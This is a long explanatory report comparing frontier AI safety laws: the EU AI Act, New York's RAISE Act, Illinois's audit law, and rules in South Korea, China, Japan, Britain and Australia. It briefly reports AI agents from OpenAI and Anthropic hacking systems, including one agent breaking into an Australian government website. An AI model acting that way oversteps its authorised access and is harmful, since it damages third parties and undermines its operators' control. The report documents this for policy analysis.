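A foreign intelligence service could easily spend more than €1 million, so the minimum doesn't guarantee protection against states. Signatories must also plan for any other attackers they expect, given what their models can do. A company with one of the world's best models would find it hard to argue that no government wants to steal it, but the Code lets the company decide which attackers to expect.

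The Code exempts a model from its security rules if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. As open models improve, more closed models will become exempt.

### Whom the Act reaches

The Act applies to models placed on the EU market, so a foreign developer can avoid its duties by staying out of that market, but not by moving its headquarters or data centres. Unlike the heavier duties in the US state laws, Article 55 has no revenue threshold, so it covers a start-up whose model used more than 10^25 operations in training, although the Code lets smaller companies write less detailed Model Reports. METR notes that the AI Office can exempt a model above the compute threshold.

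The experts who led drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the Code, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption of systemic risk. Otherwise, rules written for the few most advanced developers would apply to many companies with much less advanced models.

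IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A separate provision excludes such activities from the Act's scope. Article 55 therefore does not cover an experimental model that a company builds, tests and deletes without offering it to anyone, even if the model was dangerous.

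If a company plans to sell the model, Article 55 requires it to mitigate risks that stem from the model's development, even though the exclusion seems to leave that stage out. One way to reconcile the two is to treat the exclusion as temporary. Once the model is on the market, the provider must show that it evaluated the model and dealt with its risks, which it can do only if it started before release. On this reading, the Act affects what happens before release, but a company that never releases the model may have no obligations under it.

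The Code's commitments start earlier, before a model is released. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including through lighter tests during development, and to protect unreleased weights. But the Code is voluntary, and it is unclear how far the Commission could penalise a signatory for breaking these commitments with a model that never reached the market.

The Act is also unclear about long-term internal use. A company might keep its strongest model in-house for a year and use it to write software for its products. This is arguably no longer "research, development or prototyping", but the company hasn't placed the model on the market either. SB 53 covers this situation more clearly because it requires large developers to send California summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

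### Dates and the Digital Omnibus

The duties for new models began on August 2, 2025. Article 111 of the Act gives providers of models that were on the market before then until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on August 2, 2026.

The Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before enforcement began. It delayed much of the AI Act, but not the rules for frontier models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the new deadlines, in December 2027 and August 2028, apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a category based on what a system is used for, such as safety functions in certain products. The Omnibus left Article 55, the research exclusion and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models unchanged.

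It did make two changes that matter to frontier developers. First, the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code of practice for general-purpose models is adequate, and can no longer approve the code through a formal implementing act. Second, the AI Office now also supervises AI systems, meaning products built on a model, such as a chatbot, when the same company or group makes both the model and the system. There are some exceptions, such as systems for law enforcement.

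For those systems, the AI Office can inspect business premises in the EU, demand explanations from staff and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply with certain orders. These powers apply to the Act's rules for systems, so they don't add to the duties in Article 55. But a company like OpenAI, which sells a chatbot based on its own models, now deals with the same office over both sets of rules.

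### What the Commission can do

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, as well as access to a model so that it can run its own evaluation. It can use outside experts for the evaluation, according to a recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. SB 53 gives California's attorney general neither power.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter.

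Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and EU representatives, but it oddly omits Article 55. If a provider tested a model badly, the Commission might therefore have to evaluate the model itself before it could ask for mitigation. It could still seek to restrict the model or fine the provider, so the omission may matter little in practice.

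Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose one if a provider intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the Act;
- fails to answer a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested;
- refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate.

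For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. A fine of that size could outweigh the profit from releasing a model a few weeks early. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear its side. The provider can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

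The Commission's main constraint may be staff, because a Model Report full of raw test results is useful only if someone has the time and skill to read it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before the new powers took effect. The Code's drafters had urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100, and to pay well enough to compete for technical experts.

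### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission confirmed on September 1 that they had gone to more than 30 providers, as TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports. (Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives September 1 as the date of the requests themselves, probably because that was when they became public.)

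Some of the requests dealt with the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went particularly to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or hadn't published the required summary of their training data. This second group of requests explains how the number of recipients could far exceed the 5 to 15 providers the Code's drafters had in mind. The choice of recipients also fits the warning in the guidelines that the office will ask more questions of companies it knows less about.

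The August letter was titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's new rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request but may not mislead the AI Office if it does answer. Article 101 has no such exception for model providers, so a company that ignored the letter because of its title would be taking a serious risk.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office has separately questioned the two companies about hacking by their AI agents. When asked about OpenAI's agents in September, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have fined any provider under these rules or ordered a model off the market.

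## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law

When Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, New York's legislature had already passed a much stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Before the act took effect, New York replaced nearly all of its text with California's. Illinois copied much of both laws in 2026 and added a yearly compliance audit, which legislators in California and New York had considered and dropped.

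### The bill New York passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as both chambers passed it that June, would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime the model committed largely on its own. The bill counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, development and evaluation, so the ban would have covered a model used only in-house, for instance to write code for the company's products.

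The bill did not define "unreasonable". The developer would have first decided what counted as unreasonable, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the developer was wrong. But the attorney general could have asked the court to stop the deployment, a remedy that SB 53 does not provide.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported in December that the governor had proposed replacing the whole bill with text nearly identical to SB 53. Hochul signed the original on December 19 after negotiating a later amendment with legislators. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, the second chamber passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The amendment replaces the original article with a new one that takes effect on January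 1, 2027, so the release ban will never apply.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heavier duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
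| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk is unreasonable | Developer must follow its own framework |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court order to stop | Available | Not in the act |

The switch from spending to revenue eases the duties on well-funded young companies. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales could have faced every duty in the June bill, but under the amended law it has only the light duties of a small developer until its revenue passes $500 million. The amendment widened the law in one respect by adopting California's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at 50 casualties and includes models that evade human control.

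### What New York kept or added

The amended text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten subjects for a safety framework as California's SB 53 and has the same rules on transparency reports and false statements. Most of it will be familiar to a developer that already complies with SB 53.

California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's attorney general could therefore argue that a vague framework breaks the state's law, even though it would probably satisfy SB 53. Nobody has tested how much detail is enough.

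New York's law also applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, whereas SB 53 has no express territorial limit. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* predicted that the word "operating", which was already in the June bill, would create a de facto national standard. That seems right for public models, since the law probably covers any model New Yorkers can use. The limit matters more for internal models. New York's law does not apply if a company builds a model in California and only its Californian staff use it, but it probably does if the company's New York staff use the model too.

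A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. The statement must list the company's offices in New York, its contacts and its main owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns, or has owned in the past five years, 5% or more of the company.

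The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a large developer could easily afford. But the act also allows other penalties, and the attorney general might argue that the statement is one of the documents whose absence can cost a developer $1 million.

Large developers also share the office's running costs. California's justice department expected to need about $2 million a year and eight staff for an earlier version of SB 53, according to a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025). If New York's office cost the same and six companies split the expense equally, each would pay about $330,000 a year.

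The office's power to make rules may be the most important difference. The office may consider requiring developers to report or publish more, such as follow-up information after an incident, if that would serve safety and transparency. New York can therefore make its disclosure duties stricter without a new statute, but it probably could not use this power to bring back the ban on risky releases, because the power concerns information. California's legislature removed even a narrower rulemaking power from SB 53.

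The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a press release from the bill's sponsor, presents these provisions, the higher fine for repeat violations, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as additions to California's law. It gives a less complete account of what the New York law lacks. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own because the legislature removed them before passing the bill in June.

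### How the audit disappeared twice

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required independent audits. Legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, according to CSIS, with the first audits due in 2030. They removed the requirement before the final vote to satisfy opponents. The opponents listed by the California Assembly Privacy Committee were mostly industry groups, some of which had offered to drop their opposition if the bill changed.

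New York's RAISE Act originally had four main requirements: a safety plan, disclosure of major security incidents, a third-party audit of the plan and protection for employees who raise concerns. MultiState reports that legislators removed the last two, and that the audit had drawn complaints about its cost and effectiveness. The bill no longer included the audit when the legislature voted in June 2025, so its absence from the text Hochul signed, which CSIS notes, was not a result of her negotiations.

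Illinois legislators kept the audit requirement in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The bill had sponsors from both parties and passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The House did not amend it, and the regulatory provisions in the Senate's engrossed text match those in the enacted law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

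### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of the developer's compliance, but the auditor doesn't have to test the model. Some summaries blur this distinction. DLA Piper (2026), for example, describes third-party audits of AI models.

From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has met the requirements of the act's Section 10. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to do so. Section 10 covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two executives will approve the safeguards before every release. The auditor would look for both approvals for each model, and for evidence that the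 executives had the power to refuse.

Incident reporting and whistleblower protection fall outside Section 10, so the audit need not cover them. If a company concealed a reportable incident from the state, an auditor who kept strictly to Section 10 might never look for it. The auditor would still have reason to examine how the company handles incidents, because the company's framework must describe that.

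Illinois requires an auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. Illinois does not license auditors or require developers to change them after a set number of years, so a firm that hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

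The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions make sense for documents that describe how to defeat a model's safeguards, but they also make it harder for an auditor to keep evidence for a finding that the developer disputes.

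In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest among the people involved, and the lead auditor must sign it. The word "substantially" leaves room for small breaches. The attorney general's power to fine a developer for failing to comply with its framework has no such qualifier, so a company could pass the audit and still be fined.

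Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, an Illinois developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. If they ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. New York's June 2025 bill was stricter on this point because it would have let officials see a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required.

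Developers may not publish the first audit reports until late 2028 or later. The framework duty starts on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance in Illinois to examine. The act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. Published audit findings could cost a developer more than the fine. If it uses the same framework in California and Illinois, an Illinois auditor's finding that it broke a promise is also evidence that it violated SB 53. California's attorney general has no right under SB 53 to inspect a developer's unredacted records, but could learn from an Illinois report what those records showed.

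### Auditors and supporters

It is unclear whether Illinois will have enough qualified auditors by 2028, but developers won't need many. CSIS estimated that, as of May 2026, the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue covered only OpenAI and xAI. This count is probably too low, because it relies on public estimates of training compute and companies often keep the real figures secret. Even if the law covered ten developers, they would need only ten audits a year in total.

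An accounting firm may not want to build a specialist team for only two or three clients. Accountants developed generally accepted auditing standards mainly for financial statements, and deciding whether a company "applied appropriate mitigations" is harder than confirming a bank balance. The act allows a firm to contract with outside specialists, so accountants and safety researchers could work on an audit together.

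Those researchers may have worked for the developers or may want to. The act bars financial interests between the auditor and the developer, but it only requires the report to disclose individual staff members' conflicts of interest. A former OpenAI employee could apparently help audit OpenAI if the report disclosed the connection. A stricter rule would exclude many of the people who know most about the subject.

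Illinois makes no exception for a shortage of auditors, so a developer that cannot find one breaks the law. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, lets a company go without outside evaluators if it has searched properly and found none. The Illinois attorney general could choose not to seek a fine, and a court could treat the violation as minor, but the developer would depend on their discretion.

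OpenAI gave the clearest support of any developer to the approach shared by the three states. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, it endorsed their common framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it called "reverse federalism". Anthropic had supported SB 53, which has no audit requirement in its final form. Neither endorsement shows that the company wanted compulsory audits. A developer might accept the Illinois law, including its audits, because it prefers three similar statutes to three different ones.

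### Why the strictest state sets the working rule

All three laws have a federal equivalence clause, which lets a developer comply with state law by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated. In California and New York, the responsible office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its incident-reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses this route is excused only from the state's incident-reporting rules, and in New York it must send the state copies of its federal reports. It still needs a safety framework and, in New York, a disclosure statement.

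The Illinois clause offers developers more but is harder to satisfy. A developer that meets a designated federal standard counts as complying with the whole act, to the extent that it meets that standard. But the federal standard must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act and require independent audits that are at least roughly as strict. If Congress created a good incident-reporting system without audits, New York could accept it, but Illinois could not. The June 2026 federal scheme for voluntary access to models before release doesn't come close to meeting the Illinois conditions.

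None of the clauses recognises another state's law, so a developer can't comply with New York's law by citing a report it filed in Illinois, or with Illinois's law by following California's. It needs either separate procedures for the duties that apply in all three states or one procedure strict enough for every state.

| Subject | California | New York | Illinois | What satisfies all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
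| Safety framework | Describes the company's approach | Describes it in detail | Describes the company's approach | A detailed framework |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Risk summaries for a new model | No set format | No set format | Machine-readable | Machine-readable summaries |
| Compliance audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | A yearly audit |
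| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year | Separate filings in New York and Illinois |

(The 72 hours for Illinois comes from the statute; CSIS gives 15 days.)

For the first four subjects in the table, following a single strict procedure is usually easiest. A company gains little by writing a vaguer framework for California once it has published a detailed one for New York. The audit has a similar effect, because Illinois requires a framework that applies to the developer's frontier models, with no exception for models it trains or sells elsewhere. An auditor will therefore check promises about the same models that people use in Texas or Ohio. A developer could write a less detailed framework for Illinois to give the auditor less to check, but anyone could compare it with the California version.

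When a company registers in New York and Illinois by filing its disclosure statement and paying its fees, nothing changes for its users or regulators anywhere else.

The penalties also add up. The statutes leave duties and remedies under other laws in place. If a developer publishes one misleading statement about its framework, the three states could fine it up to $1 million each, for a total of $3 million, or up to $7 million in total if it had already violated each law. Even $7 million would be small for a company with billions in revenue.

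### Why the texts converged

CSIS argues that frontier AI rules in different places developed together, through the same people and companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the report behind California's SB 53. State legislators coordinated with each other, many of the same advocacy groups took part in both the US and the EU, and the same few companies commented on every draft. CSIS doubts that the EU exported its model, and notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order influenced both the US and the EU earlier.

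This explains why so many governments chose the safety framework as their main tool better than it explains the wording of the state laws. In June 2025, New York legislators were already dealing with many of the same companies and advocates, yet they passed a bill with its own definitions, a release ban and fines ten times higher than those in the final law. New York's text came to match California's only after Newsom had signed SB 53 and Hochul had crossed out the original bill, so imitation better explains the match.

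The wording of the Illinois act also suggests that it was not drafted independently of New York's legislation. New York's registration rule penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing, although the law defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The Illinois act uses the same undefined term in the same place. Its audit clause also requires developers to keep the unredacted report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, the same period that New York's June 2025 bill set for safety protocols.

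Political pressure may explain why Hochul chose to imitate California's text. Axios describes intense lobbying by technology companies and a planned executive order from President Trump against state AI laws. A text that the largest developers already had to follow would have been the easiest to defend against both. The companies CSIS describes may therefore have influenced New York's law mostly by making a familiar text attractive. OpenAI's later praise for a common state standard fits this account.

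The design also appeals to people who usually distrust regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This appeal may help explain the lopsided votes in Illinois.

New York gave up a stricter bill to match California, which looks more like Magnuson's race to the middle than David Vogel's California effect, in which convergence raises standards. Illinois then adopted some of the stricter parts of New York's final law, such as the 72-hour deadline and the $3 million repeat fine, and added the audit requirement, but it kept California's looser wording on how a framework describes the company's approach. Once states share a basic text, a legislature can add one duty without making companies learn a new system. Judging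 by Illinois, such additions can pass more easily than a stricter bill written from scratch.

### Michigan and Massachusetts

Two pending bills could extend this pattern. In June 2026, CSIS described Michigan's HB 4668 as far from final approval and listed Massachusetts's S. 2630 as at an earlier stage than the enacted laws. Neither seems to have passed since, and AEI's October 2026 comparison names only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted such laws.

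The Massachusetts bill largely follows California's law. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, allows 15 days for most incident reports and requires developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. If it passed in that form, a developer that already complied with the other three laws would mostly have more filing to do.

Michigan's bill would change more. It requires a yearly audit and covers models that cost as little as $5 million in computing, provided the developer spent at least $100 million on models over the previous 12 months. That would include some models below 10^26 operations. The bill is weaker than the enacted laws on incidents because it lets developers decide whether and how to report them. CSIS thinks Michigan legislators might remove or soften the audit, as California's did. If they kept it, one auditor could probably check a developer's compliance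 in both Michigan and Illinois, but Michigan would need to accept the same report.

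## South Korea, China, Japan, Britain and international commitments

A developer that already obeys the EU's AI Act and the three US state laws faces few new safety duties elsewhere. South Korea has a statute on frontier AI, but when it took effect the government believed no existing model fell under the safety rules. China requires a government security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public. Neither the EU nor the three states require this, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their chatbots in mainland China. Japan and Britain rely on cooperation, and the international commitments carry no penalties.

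### South Korea's safety duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, mostly promotes industry. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of the Act's articles (2026) includes 17 on developing AI technology and the AI industry, and one, Article 32, on the safety of the most powerful systems.

김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explains that the act's enforcement decree applies Article 32 only to a system that meets three conditions at once:

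- its training used at least 10^26 operations in total;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The compute threshold is practically the same as the US states' and ten times the EU's. None of the three conditions depends on revenue, so a start-up whose model met them all would have the same duties as Google.

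Article 32 requires a company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The company must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of both to the Minister of Science and ICT. The duty to reduce risks goes further than California's SB 53, but Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains a similar duty. Article 32 does not require the company to publish anything.

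Korean officials called these safety obligations a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). That claim is overstated, since the EU's duties for the most capable models had applied since August 2025 and California's since January 1. Jie also contrasts Korea's technical threshold with an EU law based on how people use AI, but omits the EU's own compute threshold for general-purpose models.

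### Whether any model is covered

In January 2026, the Korean government believed that no model, domestic or foreign, met the criteria. It appears not to have named a covered model since.

Compute alone can hardly explain this. Sexton reported that a handful of models were thought to have passed 10^26 operations by mid-2025, and a leading model from OpenAI or Google would presumably count as the most advanced technology. Unless the ministry lacked reliable compute figures, it must have concluded that these models posed no broad and serious threat to life, safety or rights. A developer can check its training records against the compute condition, but the threat condition depends on the ministry's judgment about harm, which could change without any change in the law.

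Companies seem unsure how the conditions fit together. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) first describes the rule as requiring all three conditions, but the filing later states that any AI above the compute threshold will be in scope. BSA is a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft.

The filing responds to a draft notice that would turn Article 32 into detailed rules. Under the draft, the duties would fall on the original developer and on any company that brings a system into scope through a "substantial modification", a term the draft does not define. A developer might train a model with 9.95 × 10^25 operations, and a customer might then fine-tune it with 1% more, bringing the total just over the 10^26 threshold. If the other conditions were met and the modification counted as substantial, the customer would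 have to assess risks from the model's whole life, including training it never saw, while the original developer would have no duties under Article 32. BSA reasonably proposes limiting the customer's duties to the risks its own changes create.

A working group that the ministry set up in March 2026 is reviewing the act. BSA, which takes part in the group, expects it to consider whether a compute threshold still makes sense and whether the duties should apply to models or to the products built on them. In August, BSA asked the ministry to delay the notice until the review ends.

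### Incident reports within 24 hours

The draft notice would add one duty that is clearly stricter than the American ones. A company would have to tell the ministry about a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its initial response within a further seven days, and report on the outcome within 15 days. The last report would have to cover the cause, the scale of the harm and a plan to prevent a recurrence. California sets a 24-hour deadline only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's normal deadline is 72 hours.

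The ministry's first draft gave companies seven days to report a serious incident, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Its position has since become stricter.

BSA objects that the new deadline is out of step with the EU's, but the EU deadlines it cites are for high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models, which weakens the comparison. Its complaint about the definition of an incident is stronger, because the draft covers any case in which a malfunction or similar cause harms someone's life, body or fundamental rights. Under Korea's constitution, those rights include privacy and the protection of honour. If a chatbot falsely told users that a named person was a criminal, the company might have to report it within a day, though this would not be a critical safety incident in California.

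BSA warns that companies might respond by assessing fewer risks, so that fewer events count as risks that came true. It wants a list of specific severe harms instead, and wants the deadline to start running only once a company has confirmed an incident. The second change would let a company postpone the deadline by investigating slowly.

### Local representatives and fines

The AI Basic Act applies to foreign systems that affect users in Korea, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains, so developers can't avoid it by training a model abroad. Foreign companies must also appoint a representative in Korea if they meet any one of three thresholds listed in The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*: worldwide annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $681 million), Korean sales of 10 billion won (about $6.8 million) or a million daily users in Korea. OpenAI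 and Google are among the companies that must appoint one.

The representative submits the Article 32 results and keeps in contact with the ministry. This is more an extra registration than a new kind of duty, since the EU also has a rule on representatives and New York will require disclosure statements.

Anthropic was the only foreign AI company that had reported a representative when Son checked for the Korean outlet DigitalToday in 2026. It named its Korean subsidiary. The rule on representatives depends on a company's size, not on what its models can do, so naming one doesn't mean the government treats Claude as a covered model.

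OpenAI said it would comply but had not yet filed. It had just appointed a representative under Korea's privacy law, updating its privacy policy one day before the deadline. The privacy law's guidance period was ending, while the AI Basic Act's still had months to run. A ministry official told Son that companies were still working out how much authority a representative should have, and that they worried more about the effect on their contracts and their position under international law than about the penalty, so the prospect of fines may not explain why OpenAI acted on the privacy law first.

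South Korea's fines are small, with a maximum of 30 million won (about $20,300), roughly a fiftieth of SB 53's maximum for one violation. New York's fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement would exceed the Korean maximum in three weeks. According to Jie, the ministry issues a corrective order first and fines only a company that ignores it. The law firm BKL, writing about the draft decree, lists failure to appoint a representative as a separate ground for a fine.

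These fines are mostly suspended for now. The government promised a grace period of at least a year without investigations or sanctions, so the period could end in January 2027 or later. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* mentions exceptions for serious harm. The ministry says that the duties already apply and that it has deferred only the penalties. But as long as the ministry regards no model as covered, Article 32 requires nothing of frontier developers.

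### China's assessment before release

China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who provides these services to the public in mainland China, including through an interface that other companies build on. They exclude companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there. A model used only by its developer's staff therefore falls outside these rules, however capable it is.

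A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this covers almost any general chatbot, and companies complete the process before launch. A developer offering its own model goes through the full procedure, while a company building an app on a model already on file usually needs only a simpler local registration.

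The technical standard used for the assessment sets pass marks that a company can't lower by writing a modest safety framework. None of the Western laws contor set such marks. In the version published in 2024, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

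The tests mostly concern illegal or politically forbidden content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. They would not show whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone make a bioweapon. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses such dangers, but it is only guidance. The Chinese procedure is therefore stricter than the EU's about permission to release a model but much less demanding about catastrophic risk. A company could not use an assessment under the Chinese standard to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice, or vice versa.

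China also has the shortest incident deadlines. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure must report a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident within one hour, and most other network operators must do so within four hours. The rules bind a model developer only as the operator of an online service in China. A leak of more than a million people's personal data would be serious enough to report, as would direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). If a model evaded its developer's control but did no such damage, these rules would probably not require a report, though SB 53 might.

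Chinese authorities can have a foreign service blocked if it reaches users in China without following the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves bar users in China, so the absence of American developers does not show that the assessment drove them away. The Chinese rules mainly bind Chinese developers, some of which fall below the Western compute and revenue thresholds.

### Japan, Britain and Australia

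Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion act in May 2025. Businesses are supposed to cooperate with the government's AI policies, and the government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance or advice. The act has no compute threshold and no deadline for reporting incidents. It also has no fines, and a frontier developer that ignored the government's advice would not be penalised under it. Other laws, such as those on privacy, still apply.

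Britain has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with leading developers, including American ones. A developer that takes part does more than SB 53 requires, but it can withdraw, hand over a model late or refuse a particular kind of access without breaking the law.

This arrangement will probably last a while. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated in November that international principles should come first.

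Australia plans to go further. 김 reports that its government announced plans in November 2026 to require independent evaluation and incident reports from frontier developers that want to do business in the country, under a new dedicated regulator. The thresholds and dates are still undecided. If the plan became law and "independent evaluation" meant outside experts testing the model, it would add a binding duty. California and New York only require developers to disclose such tests. Illinois requires a yearly audit of a developer's compliance, but the audit need not include testing the model. The EU's Code calls for outside testing but is voluntary. In September, OpenAI had told the Australian government that one of its AI agents had broken into a government website, and the government thought it had received too little information.

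### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty companies have signed them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The signatories also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, have people inside and outside the company test their models, and explain how outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing risks.

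The commitments did not provide for anyone to check compliance. Governments might have used the Paris meeting for this, but according to CSIS, the summits were moving away from safety by then. Outsiders did some of the checking. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, which left eight signatories without one.

Google, a signatory to the Seoul commitments, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety information weeks later. That August, Time magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking the commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and nothing further followed. If a large developer did the same today with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, it would violate SB 53's rule on transparency reports, and California could seek a fine.

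### G7 reporting and the Manchester Compact

The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Since February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting scheme based on that code. A company answers a questionnaire on topics such as how it identifies risks, secures its systems and handles incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

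The OECD does not verify the answers, and a company that declines to take part faces no penalty. California's SB 53 may unintentionally give the scheme some legal force, because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to documents that the act requires. If a frontier developer lied about its bioweapons testing in the OECD questionnaire, California's attorney general could probably treat that as a violation.

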